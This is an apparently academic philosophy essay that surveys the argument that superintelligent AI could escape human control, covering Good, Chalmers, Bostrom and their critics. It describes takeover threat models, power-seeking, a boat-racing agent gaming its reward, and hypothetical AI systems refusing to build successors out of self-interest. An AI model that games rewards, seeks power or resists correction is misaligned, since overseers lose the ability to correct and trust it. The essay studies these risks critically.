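# The control problem for advanced AI as a question for philosophy

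## The control problem and the standard argument for it

The control problem is how to make sure that an artificial intelligence (AI) system more capable than its makers does what they want, or at least does them no great harm. The worry predates computers. Vold and Harris (2021) recount in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* that the novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines might one day hold supremacy over the world, and that Alan Turing told the public in 1951 to expect intelligent machines to take control eventually. Philosophers took up the subject late, and they mostly discuss it through the argument that machines far more intelligent than people may be built, and that this creates a serious risk of human extinction or something about as bad.

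Accounts of the argument often begin with a paragraph by the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, usually dated 1965, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion" and that human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

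Good was recommending the machine more than warning against it. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. The control problem appears in the proviso that ends the passage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom includes the proviso when he quotes the passage in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the dangers of such machines. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, stops quoting just before it. So does Awret (2012) in *Introduction*, which opens a journal symposium on Chalmers's paper.

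People can control ordinary machines because somebody understands the design well enough to predict, test and repair what the machine does. In Good's series of machines that design machines, people design only the first. Their intentions reach the tenth machine only through the nine before it, and checking the tenth design would take an ability that people now lack. Good's remedy is to ask the machine for help, but that requires a cooperative machine before anyone has the means of making it cooperative, which is roughly the original problem. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence, which is that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

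### How the idea reached philosophers

Good was an eminent academic, but the paper made little impression at the time. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, introduced the word "singularity" for the coming change in 1983 and popularized it with the 1993 essay. He named human extinction as a possible outcome and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

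Discussion then took place largely outside universities, on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the independent Singularity Institute. Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, suspected that academics resisted the idea because it seemed speculative, and he called their resistance a shame. An invitation to speak at the institute's 2009 Singularity Summit in New York spurred him to write his own paper. It set out the case for superintelligence as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion could see what they had to deny.

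The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* followed with two special issues of commentary. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers counted 26 articles, whose contributors included nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers. By his count, about four endorsed the claim that an intelligence explosion is likely, another eleven or so leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical and about seven were thoroughly sceptical. Only three of those seven engaged with his premises in detail. People who write for a symposium are not a random sample of their profession, so the tally is poor evidence of what philosophers in general thought, but it does show that philosophers had started to argue about an intelligence explosion in their own journals.

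Most of Chalmers's formal argument concerns whether superintelligence will come, while Bostrom put more weight on what goals it would have. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) stated two theses about the goals of intelligent machines that almost every later version of the argument uses, and his 2014 book built a full case around the control problem. He also dropped the word "singularity", which had picked up too many meanings and a utopian aura. Brundage (2015) reviewed the book and judged it markedly clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the earlier literature. Even so, seven years later Vold and Harris wrote in a handbook of digital ethics that hardly anyone had explicitly laid out the argument's structure, and they attempted to do so themselves.

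### The terms

Superintelligence is AI far more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Chalmers calls it AI++ and suggests that it be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He uses AI+ for AI that is more intelligent than the most intelligent human by any margin. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of AI designs a better one, and many authors use "the singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion. Superintelligence could also arrive without an explosion, through many years of ordinary human research.

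An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, a survey of the debate for philosophers by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, gives the example of an AI system whose final goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Money is useful to such a system because it pays for research assistants and for computers to search through possible proofs.

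Most writers who discuss what a machine "wants" use the word in a limited sense. Vold and Harris treat a system's goals as a way of describing the strategies it follows, and say that the argument assumes neither consciousness nor malice. They borrow Stephen Hawking's example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without necessarily hating ants. Chalmers grants that even this limited sense might be a kind of anthropomorphism, but keeps it as a working assumption.

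A system is misaligned when it has goals, or behaves in ways, that the people responsible for it did not intend and would not want. Small cases are common, and Bales and colleagues describe two from reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task without being told how to do it, a reward signal scores each attempt, and training adjusts the system towards whatever scored well. In one case, developers wanted a system to win a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points, but it steered the boat in circles, collecting points indefinitely. In the other, researchers trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to collect shields for protection, and kept collecting them in places that had no monsters. The first problem came from a badly chosen reward, and the second from a habit that worked well in training but was useless in a new setting. Neither system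 hurt anyone, and calling a system misaligned does not by itself imply that it is dangerous.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The second half of the definition matters because even if machines would be unlikely to kill everybody, people might still lose all say over their future. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, takes Bostrom's use of the phrase to mean simply extinction, whereas Vold and Harris found only one scholar who restricts existential risk to extinction.

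### The argument in steps

Authors divide the argument differently. A version that keeps the parts in dispute separate goes like this, with what a critic can deny in brackets:

1. People may build superintelligence, perhaps soon after they build AI that matches a human. (Progress may stop short of that, or take so long that there is plenty of time to prepare.)
2. A superintelligent system need not have good goals. (A mind that capable might work out what is right and act on it.)
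3. Most final goals give such a system reason to seek power. (The reason may be weak, or may not apply to the goals that real systems have.)
4. People could not reliably correct or stop the system. (Testing, confinement, an off switch or help from other AI systems might be enough.)
5. So there is a serious risk of existential catastrophe. (The steps may not add up to this, even if each is true in some sense.)

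Bostrom called the second claim the orthogonality thesis. The third rests on instrumental convergence, his term for the idea that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same means.

Each claim rules out a different reason not to worry. If great intelligence brought good values, a machine beyond human control might be welcome. If odd goals gave no reason to seek power, a machine devoted to counting grains of sand could be harmless. And if people could always correct the system, they could fix a bad goal like any other fault. Speed matters less than Good's picture suggests. A fast intelligence explosion would leave people less time to notice mistakes, but Vold and Harris observe that recent discussions have moved away from the idea, because people have their own incentives to keep improving AI and because a system short of superintelligence could still do great damage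 if it ran something critical enough, such as military decisions. Bales and colleagues add that AI systems might gain power through their numbers, since software is easy to copy, or because people hand power over to them.

Published versions also differ in how strong their conclusions are. Vold and Harris use four premises and conclude only that it is possible to build AI systems that pose an existential threat. This is much weaker than the claim that there is a serious risk, because many things that people could build never get built. Bales and colleagues partly fill the gap by asking why anyone would deploy a dangerous system. They give three reasons: some people will not take the danger seriously, companies and governments will compete, and a system might appear safe during development and become dangerous only afterwards. They advise readers to take the arguments as aiming at plausibility,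 well short of proof. Two people who accept all the premises as possibilities can therefore still disagree widely about how serious the risk is.

### Overblown or ill-posed

Critics who say that the argument fails may mean one of two things. The first is that the problem is overblown, because the premises make sense but at least one is improbable. Agar, for example, grants that people could probably do little to stop a superintelligence that formed the goal of wiping out humanity, but he denies that AI research is likely to produce one. He compares the control problem to the problem of building longer-lasting batteries for electric cars. Nobody had solved that problem, but the trend of the technology showed where a solution would come from. He contrasts this with recovering a live *Tyrannosaurus* from the Cretaceous, a problem with no such trend behind it. On Agar's view, delaying AI would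 only delay the solution to the control problem.

The other complaint is that the problem is ill-posed, either because a premise has no clear meaning or because the premises do not fit together. On the first point, Chalmers notes that his argument assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared across systems; otherwise "more intelligent than any human" has no definite meaning. Müller and Cannon (2021) make the second objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They reduce the argument to two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means general intelligence in the first and mere skill at finding means to a given goal in the second, so the conclusion does not follow. Häggström (2021) replied that careful analysis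 of the concepts leaves the argument "very much alive and kicking".

This difference determines which replies are useful. Defenders often say that a small chance of an enormous loss is worth taking seriously, and Bostrom makes that point about the intelligence explosion on the same page as Good's passage. The reply is at least relevant to someone who thinks the danger improbable. It doesn't help a claim that has no clear meaning, because such a claim has no probability to multiply by the size of the loss, and it cannot repair an invalid argument. Clearer definitions might fix both the claim and the argument, but they would not persuade Agar.

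Some objections belong partly to both kinds. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the claim about power, and that none of the leading defences establishes a version strong enough. This objection is mainly about missing support, but it is also partly about bad fit, because a defender who argues for a weaker version of the claim and then relies on a stronger one has changed the premise.

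### Three questions to keep apart

Discussions of the control problem often confuse three questions: whether the argument is sound, whether the problem differs in kind from controlling an employee, a company or a nuclear power station, and whether philosophers should spend their time on it. They usually do this by treating a doubtful premise as proof that the whole subject is a waste of time.

The answers can differ. Vold and Harris put the probability of the catastrophe very low, yet they describe loss of control as a kind of existential risk that is new with AI, whereas the risks from arms races and weapons have parallels in other technologies. Müller and Cannon reject the argument but still hold that discussing so large a risk is justified, even for someone who thinks it very unlikely. Someone could also consistently accept every premise and conclude that the remaining work belongs to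 engineers. Bales and colleagues would disagree with that conclusion, because they think the debate depends on issues in decision theory, ethics and the philosophy of mind.

Two contributors to the 2012 symposium thought that talking much about the singularity was a bad idea because other things mattered more. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, named environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett named people's dependence on the internet. Chalmers answered that a topic can be important even if others matter more. If there is even a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion within a century, he wrote, at least a hundred or so people should be thinking hard about it now. That seems right, but it leaves open how many of them should be philosophers.

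## From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers's 2010 paper is still a good place to start on the claim that people may build superintelligence. Chalmers argues from three premises: there will be AI, meaning a system at least as intelligent as an average human; if there is AI, there will be AI+; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++. He calls these the equivalence, extension and amplification premises, and qualifies each with a rough timeframe and the phrase "absent defeaters".

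Chalmers keeps the timeframes loose on purpose. Human-level AI comes "before long", meaning within centuries, and each later step comes "soon after", meaning within decades. He thought "within years" would be a reasonable guess for the later steps, but the slower schedule makes the premises harder to reject. It also distances the argument from some bad forecasts, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1996 prediction of a singularity by 2021. Chalmers thought human-level AI would more likely than not exist before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, by about 2040.

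A defeater is anything that stops a system, human or artificial, from using its capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban on research. The definition has to be fairly narrow. If it covered everything that could prevent superintelligence, the argument would conclude only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. The boundary is still unclear, and Chalmers admits that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity was never there. The concession is significant because someone who expects a lack of energy or money to stall progress can accept the whole argument, count the shortage as a defeater, and still expect no superintelligence.

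### Whether human-level AI is possible

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly by appealing to brain emulation, which he defines as simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that it consists of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways. He also argues that people will eventually be able to emulate that machine, and that an emulation would be AI.

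Several well-known philosophical objections to AI have limited bearing on whether it could become superintelligent. Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that AI need not be an ordinary computer, and that if brains can use such processes, engineers might be able to build machines that do too. John Searle and Ned Block argue that an emulated brain might have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by defining intelligence purely in terms of behaviour, since a mindless system with superintelligent outputs would still transform the world. The remaining objection is a strong form of dualism, on which something non-physical drives behaviour and cannot be copied, but Chalmers sees little evidence for it.

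Chalmers also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to produce it faster. In the 2012 symposium, Carl Shulman and Bostrom objected that creatures who wonder how easily intelligence evolves can only exist where it did evolve, so their own existence may be weak evidence about the odds. Chalmers replied that intelligence seems to have evolved separately in octopuses, which is evidence that does not depend on human existence in the same way. But he conceded enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role and rest the premise mainly on emulation.

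Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith reject the premise that AI can match human intelligence. They argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) that this is mathematically impossible, and they restate the case in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. People and their surroundings are complex systems in Landgrebe and Smith's technical sense, meaning that they keep evolving, depend on context and never settle into equilibrium. Mathematics can model such systems only partially, so on this view no program can reproduce what they do.

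The formal core of the argument is a property called ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking across all cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a process without this property, in which a gambler's wealth is multiplied each round by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged over all gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round. Yet a typical gambler, who wins about as often as he loses, loses about 5% of his wealth a round, because a win and a loss together multiply it by 0.9. Human life is far less regular than this, and past data from it may be a poor guide to what comes next. Machine learning assumes that a system's training examples and the cases it meets later come from the same distribution. If they don't, a system with excellent results in training may still fail on later cases.

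Landgrebe and Smith reject the emulation argument because they think nobody could obtain the model, not because they think minds are non-physical. The model would require the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, together with the environment with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. They add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one history of the system and would not predict an open environment.

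The last point does not seem to count against Chalmers's argument. A living person is also one history of such a system and cannot predict an open environment either. Yet Landgrebe and Smith hold that people respond adequately to new situations without any preparation, an ability they call intelligence. An emulation that could do the same would be AI in Chalmers's sense. The difficulty of measuring a brain is a better objection, but it is strongest against a particle-by-particle copy of a particular person, and Chalmers requires only approximate patterns of behaviour.

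The computer scientist William Rapaport makes a similar complaint in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He points out that human ability covers a range and that a machine only has to fall somewhere within it. People are not perfect drivers, so it is odd to demand that a self-driving car be as reliable as a mathematical proof. He also thinks that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that today's mathematics is inadequate, since they never prove that no other kind of model could exist. Smith came close to granting this in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), where he said that overcoming the barriers would take a mathematical revolution greater than the invention of calculus. Such a revolution would be extraordinary, but it is logically possible.

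### Where AI stood in late 2026

By the time Landgrebe and Smith restated their case, other people were saying that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the two call impossible, already existed. A group from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science argued in the journal *Nature* that current systems have it, according to EuroZprávy.cz's *Je hotovo. Umělá inteligence dosáhla lidské úrovně, tvrdí část vědců* (2026), a Czech news report. The group requires enough breadth and depth across fields such as mathematics, language and science, but not perfection or expertise in everything, since Einstein would fail that test. Their evidence includes a Turing test from March 2025, in which people judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

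In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Both have commercial reasons to say so, and the AGI Society observes in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that neither man named a definition or a test. Their claims are hard to assess without one, because the meaning of "AGI" has shifted since the term spread beyond the technical literature, as Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026).

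Landgrebe and Smith reply that test scores are poor evidence. They cite OpenAI's audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. The audit found material flaws in 59.4% of those problems and signs that models had seen some of the answers in training. They acknowledge that a flawed test does not show that the ability is missing, but they predict that machines will fail on tests built from constantly renewed material that developers cannot optimise for.

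ARC-AGI-3 partially tests that prediction by putting a system into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, where it has to work out the goal and how things behave. The AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the organisers' standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly answer that any benchmark is still a fixed sample from a fixed distribution. But it is then hard to say what would count as evidence against them, other than a machine that could cope with every situation, which no human can do.

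None of this settles what general intelligence is, but Chalmers sets a fairly low standard. He asks only for the level of an average human, judged by behaviour. By that standard, the equivalence premise looks either already true or very close to it, about halfway through the period in which he would have been surprised to see it come true. He had thought that nobody was close to finding the right algorithms. The systems that meet or nearly meet his standard came from machine learning, one of the possible routes he had listed, and were built without emulating a brain.

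### From human-level AI to AI+

The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces human-level AI, improving the method will produce AI+. Most of this is true by definition, and the only real question is whether the method that produces human-level AI will be extendible.

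Some methods of producing human-level intelligence cannot be improved to produce greater intelligence. Biological reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not make more intelligent babies. Brain emulation has the same limitation, because beyond a certain point a more accurate emulation only matches the original brain more closely. Emulation therefore gives Chalmers little direct support for the extension premise, although it provides his best argument for the equivalence premise. He suggests that emulations would still speed up the search for something better, for example by running on faster hardware or by letting researchers experiment on them.

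Machine learning fits the argument more easily, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. If human-level AI has come by that route, Chalmers does not need his detour through emulation. A critic could still say that human intelligence happens to be a peak, or that people can build minds only up to their own level. Chalmers finds neither idea very plausible in advance, and it would be a strange coincidence if the limit fell exactly there. But the argument depends heavily on the words "easily improved" in the definition. Programmers can nearly always improve a program somewhat, but that does not tell us how many improvements are left or how large they are.

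### The amplification premise

Good's reasoning about machines that design machines comes in at the last step, and Chalmers turns it into an argument by induction. Let AI1 be the first AI+ and AI0 its creator. Let δ (delta) be the gap in intelligence between them. AI2 is then a system that AI1 creates and that is more intelligent than AI1 by at least δ, AI3 stands in the same relation to AI2, and so on. The argument runs:

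1. If there is AI+, there is an AI1.
2. For every n above zero, if there is an AIn, then absent defeaters there will be an AIn+1.
3. If there is an AIn for every n, there will be AI++.
4. So if there is AI+, then absent defeaters there will be AI++.

Line 1 is true by definition. Line 3 needs care, because whether the steps add up to superintelligence depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. He also restates the argument in terms of specific abilities, such as programming, for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing that can be measured.

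That leaves line 2, which depends on the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. If it is true, a designer that is 10% more intelligent than its own designer can make a system at least 10% more intelligent than itself. Without the thesis, there is no reason to expect intelligence to keep increasing at the same rate through the series.

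How much more intelligent successive generations of AI become depends heavily on whether the gains shrink. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the series passes a hundredfold increase in 49 generations. At one generation a year, that takes about half a century, which just about fits "within decades". If each gain is instead half the previous one (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the first three compound to about 18%, and the total never rises above about 21%, however many generations follow. Both series begin with the same 10% gain, so someone who saw only that step could not tell which series they were in.

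Returns can also diminish without ever reaching a ceiling. If the first generation gained 10% and later ones gained a half of that, a third of that, a quarter of that and so on, intelligence would grow without limit, but a hundredfold increase would take around 6 × 10¹⁹ generations. Chalmers therefore has to assume more than that improvement is always possible. But his thesis need only hold within one class of systems that people can start, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. He mentions a hundred generations as a possible cut-off.

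Speed might help, because faster designers would shorten each generation, although Chalmers distinguishes speed from intelligence and does not count a system as more intelligent merely because it thinks faster. Suppose that a machine needs two years to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and that this pattern continues indefinitely. The generations then take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. The infinite version is physically impossible. A finite version would still shorten the timetable, but only the first of the arithmetic examples would benefit much, since the halving series would just approach its 21% limit sooner.

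### Turing and the average person

Chalmers's argument relies heavily on the proportionality thesis, but his paper gives it very little support. He says that a 10% increase in the relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs and so to a gain of more than 10% in the next generation, but this mostly restates the thesis in a stronger form. His only evidence is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average human. He suggests that the difference in their design abilities was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human would have designed nothing of importance.

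In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad makes two objections to this. First, the example covers only one point on a curve. Even if a small advantage in the designer produced a large advantage in the design at the birth of computing, the thesis has to hold over a long series of improvements, and critics need not deny that it held once. Second, that point is a very favourable one, because early researchers in a field can make the easy discoveries and have not yet run into the shortages that slow their successors. The halving series illustrates the same problem, since it also starts well, at 10%.

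The other objection is that Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design. Thorstad thinks that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. If so, the example can't show that design ability rises in step with intelligence. Chalmers could base the argument on design ability alone, since he allows other capacities to replace intelligence in it. Thorstad replies that it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small.

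This last point is perhaps the most damaging. Calling the gap small requires a measure of design ability that doesn't depend on what people manage to design. If the gap is measured by results, it was enormous, and the results were not disproportionate to it.

The objections show that the example gives almost no support to a claim about dozens of generations. Chalmers wrote only that there is "some plausibility" in such theses, but even that is stronger than his evidence warrants. The objections do not show that the proportionality thesis is false, though Thorstad gives five separate reasons for expecting growth to slow, including the tendency of good ideas to become harder to find.

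It also matters how much the worry about control depends on the amplification premise. A series that levelled off 21% above its starting point could still leave people with machines more capable than their makers. Similarly, *Rebooting the Singularity*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author, separates a weak version of the claim about rapid progress from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety.

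### What might get in the way

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles by which part of the argument they would undermine. Structural obstacles would mean that no self-amplifying ability exists. Intelligence might have an upper limit close to the human level, people might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or increases in intelligence might bring diminishing returns. He thinks diminishing returns are the most serious of these obstacles. He is much less worried about an upper limit, because it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near one.

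Correlation obstacles are less familiar. Programming ability might grow explosively without improving the abilities people care about. A system could be superb at writing systems like itself but no better than its predecessors at science or making peace. Chalmers accepts that how far such abilities correlate is an open question. He replies that an ability need not correlate with design skill in the designer, as long as better designers can build systems that have it. For instance, he doubts that better designers would be happier, but finds it somewhat more plausible that they could create happier systems.

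Manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, arise when the capacity exists but nobody uses it. Some depend on circumstances, such as a global war or a shortage of energy. Chalmers expects energy to last for many generations of AI+ but cannot rule out disasters. Other defeaters are motivational, and he thinks these are the most likely. As the event approaches, most people might not want to go ahead, or governments might prevent the research by legal, financial or military means. AI+ systems might also decline to build successors, either because people designed them that way or because they realise that a more intelligent successor is not in their interests, in which case they would have a control problem of their own.

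He does not argue separately for ranking motivation first, but the ranking fits the rest of his view. If the capacity probably exists and the resources are probably sufficient, a decision to stop is the main thing left that could prevent superintelligence. He was less sure that such a decision would last. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the United States would not try to prevent AI+, because holding back would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. A single AI+ that greatly valued making more intelligent successors might also be enough to restart the process, though any earlier AI+ systems might be able to block it.

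### The replies of 2012

The symposium on the paper let critics say which premise they rejected. Chalmers classified the attitudes in 25 of the 26 articles, leaving out Richard Brown's, which is about consciousness. None of the four enthusiasts was an academic philosopher, and Selmer Bringsjord was the only academic philosopher among the seven thorough sceptics. The AI researchers were more divided, with three enthusiasts and two thorough sceptics.

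Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that a series of machines starting with ordinary AI can never reach AI++. Some problems are beyond any Turing machine, the idealised model of an ordinary computer, and he claimed that a machine at Turing's level can never create one above it. Chalmers answered that superintelligence need not involve a higher class of computation. Mice and Einstein may well belong to the same class despite the large gap between them, so there may be plenty of room above Einstein too. And if human brains do exceed Turing machines, as Bringsjord also held, they presumably do so through some natural process that engineers could use. Chalmers's reply seems right, because Bringsjord's premise concerns which problems a machine can solve in principle, whereas "more intelligent" ordinarily has to do with how well it solves them.

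Drew McDermott came closer to the weak spot when he objected that if each increase in intelligence is exponentially smaller than the one before, the series will approach a limit. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked a definition, since every step in the series must be at least δ. This reply is correct and protects the inference, but it doesn't support line 2 of the induction, the claim that steps of that size will keep coming. McDermott's shrinking series describes how that claim could be false.

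McDermott also doubted that any method of improvement is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that he needed extendibility only for the short step from AI to AI+, and that more intelligent systems would find new methods as they went along. He then argued that even a ceiling might not matter much. McDermott allowed that there could be hundreds of AI+ systems. Chalmers argued that if together they could do in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses did in five years, they would be at least as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, if not mice. This is a real fallback, but it relies on growth in speed and numbers, whereas the induction was meant to show growth in intelligence.

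Chalmers especially liked an objection from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. A superteacher is someone whom people have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The wording is almost identical to that of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, yet hardly anybody expects a teaching explosion. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better teachers in turn, and that the limits of the brain may bring diminishing returns. An AI that designs other AIs can avoid the limits of the brain by building a larger system, but there may be other causes of diminishing returns.

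Chalmers expressed "a mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis. He suspected that the success of his argument depended largely on it, and he could offer no knockdown argument of his own.

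## Can intelligence be compared across minds and machines?

To say that one machine is 10% more intelligent than another requires a measure of intelligence, and Chalmers's argument requires one that works for people, computer programs and mice. To keep the argument simple, he assumed that such a measure exists. If none exists, anyone assessing how likely the danger is would first have to restate the control problem. Müller and Cannon object separately that the word "intelligence" changes its meaning between premises.

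### One property, or many

Psychologists have a reason to treat intelligence as one thing, since people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The common factor behind these correlations is called g, for general intelligence. Chalmers notes that many researchers accept g but that others dispute it, including Cosma Shalizi, who argued in 2007 that it is a statistical artefact. Someone who accepts g for humans can still doubt that it extends to machines, because human test scores correlate in a population whose members all have the same kind of brain. The correlation fails for some machines, such as a pocket calculator, which is better at arithmetic than any person but can do nothing else.

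Three contributors to the 2012 symposium suspected that AI would leave out something essential to intelligence. Susan Greenfield named understanding, Francis Heylighen embodiment and Chris Nunn culture. Chalmers replied that his argument does not depend on any particular account of intelligence. He said that anyone who thinks intelligence is really understanding can substitute that word throughout, and that engineers can give an AI system a robot body and place it among other intelligent systems.

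Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be so anthropocentric that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers answered that even an anthropocentric measure would capture something people care about, so an explosion on that measure would still matter enormously. He added that the argument might also work with a less human-centred measure. The first reply seems right as far as it goes. If people fear machines that outdo them at science, war and persuasion, they want a human-centred list of abilities.

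Tests designed for people can also mislead when given to machines. A law exam is a fair guide to whether a person will make a useful lawyer, partly because people who can pass it can usually also do things it doesn't test, such as noticing that a client is confused. A machine might pass without any of those other abilities. Chalmers concedes that a measure that correlates well with various abilities in humans may not do so in artificial systems.

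The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci had complained earlier and more bluntly. After hearing Chalmers present the argument in New York in 2009, he wrote on his blog, Rationally Speaking, that Chalmers had consistently refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++, which he called "a pretty grave sin" in a philosophy talk. A reader who posted a link to a recording replied that the talk did define them. The 2010 paper does define them, by comparison with an average human, the most intelligent human and a mouse. But these definitions take intelligence for granted, and Pigliucci had a better complaint about that. When audience members asked how anyone could measure intelligence, Chalmers said that he needed only a quantity called G. Pigliucci objected that Chalmers had not specified G, the abilities that went with it, or the mathematical function connecting them. The paper provides the mathematics but leaves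 the choice of G open.

### The choice of scale

Even if somebody found a way to score intelligence, there would be a further difficulty, which Chalmers himself points out. If his argument succeeds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some other scale, perhaps a logarithmic one.

The same machines, with the same abilities, can appear to improve explosively or slowly depending on the scale used to measure intelligence. If a very intelligent person scores 100 and each generation of machines doubles the previous score, the seventh generation scores 12,800, more than the hundredfold increase that Chalmers suggests as a mark of superintelligence. If every score is replaced with its logarithm to base 10, the person scores 2, each doubling of the original score adds about 0.3, and the seventh generation scores about 4.1, roughly twice the human score. On this scale, a hundredfold increase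 takes 658 doublings of the original score.

Chalmers replies that the only relevant scales are those that fit ordinary judgements well enough for "far greater than human" to keep its usual meaning. This is why the comparison with a mouse is useful. His reply is incomplete, though, because ordinary judgements about the size of gaps in intelligence are vague. Few people have a firm view on whether the gap between a mouse and a dog is bigger than the gap between a dog and a human.

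For the control problem, though, the choice of scale matters less than it might seem, because rescaling never changes whether a system is more capable than its makers at a given task. A machine that can defeat every attempt to switch it off can do so whatever scale is used to measure its intelligence. The choice of scale does affect claims about rates, such as that progress is exponential, that it is levelling off, or that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design machines.

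### The argument without intelligence

The original argument used intelligence in two roles. To avoid relying on a single property called intelligence, Chalmers replaces it with two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of it can create systems with more still. H is a capacity that people care about for its own sake or for its effects.

The formal version starts with parameters, functions that assign a positive number to every cognitive system. A parameter measures a capacity if a higher number always means more of that capacity. For any parameter G, Chalmers defines G′ as the highest value of G that a system can produce in something it creates. If G is programming ability, a person's G′ is the programming ability of the best artificial programmer the person could build.

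G *strictly tracks* H if a rise in G always brings at least a proportionate rise in H, so that for any systems a and b, H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b) whenever G(a) > G(b). G *loosely tracks* H if, for every level of H, there is a level of G above which every system has at least that much H. Under loose tracking, H has no ceiling as G rises, but it need not rise at any particular rate.

G is self-amplifying relative to people if people can build a system with more G than they have, and if G strictly tracks G′ in the line of ever-better systems that starts with them. The argument then needs two premises:

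1. G is self-amplifying relative to people.
2. G loosely tracks H in the systems that follow.

If both are true, then absent defeaters there will be systems far beyond the human level in both G and H.

Programming ability is a natural choice for G. If humans score 100 and the best system they can build scores 120, then the human G′ is 120 and the system's G is 1.2 times the human G. By strict tracking, the system's G′ must be at least 1.2 times the human G′, so it can build a system that scores at least 144. That system can build a successor that scores at least 172.8, and so on, with each generation gaining at least 20%. The 26th generation passes 10,000, a hundred times the human level.

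Let H be scientific ability. Loose tracking means that for any given standard in science, there is a programming score above which every system in the series meets that standard. The series eventually passes every programming score, so it eventually meets the standard. If a hundredfold gain in science took a thousandfold gain in programming, 38 generations would be enough.

Political ability, such as skill at winning allies or getting rival states to keep an agreement, fits the pattern less well, because an excellent programmer can be a terrible diplomat. Chalmers's fallback position requires only that better programmers can *build* better diplomats. But someone still has to show that programming skill helps with this, since the hard part may be finding out what works on people.

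"Explosion" may also be too strong a word for the growth in H. Suppose that every tenfold gain in programming ability adds one fixed unit of scientific ability. If programming ability grows by 20% a generation, scientific ability gains a unit only about every 13 generations. This satisfies loose tracking, and the conclusion follows, although science would progress steadily and possibly slowly.

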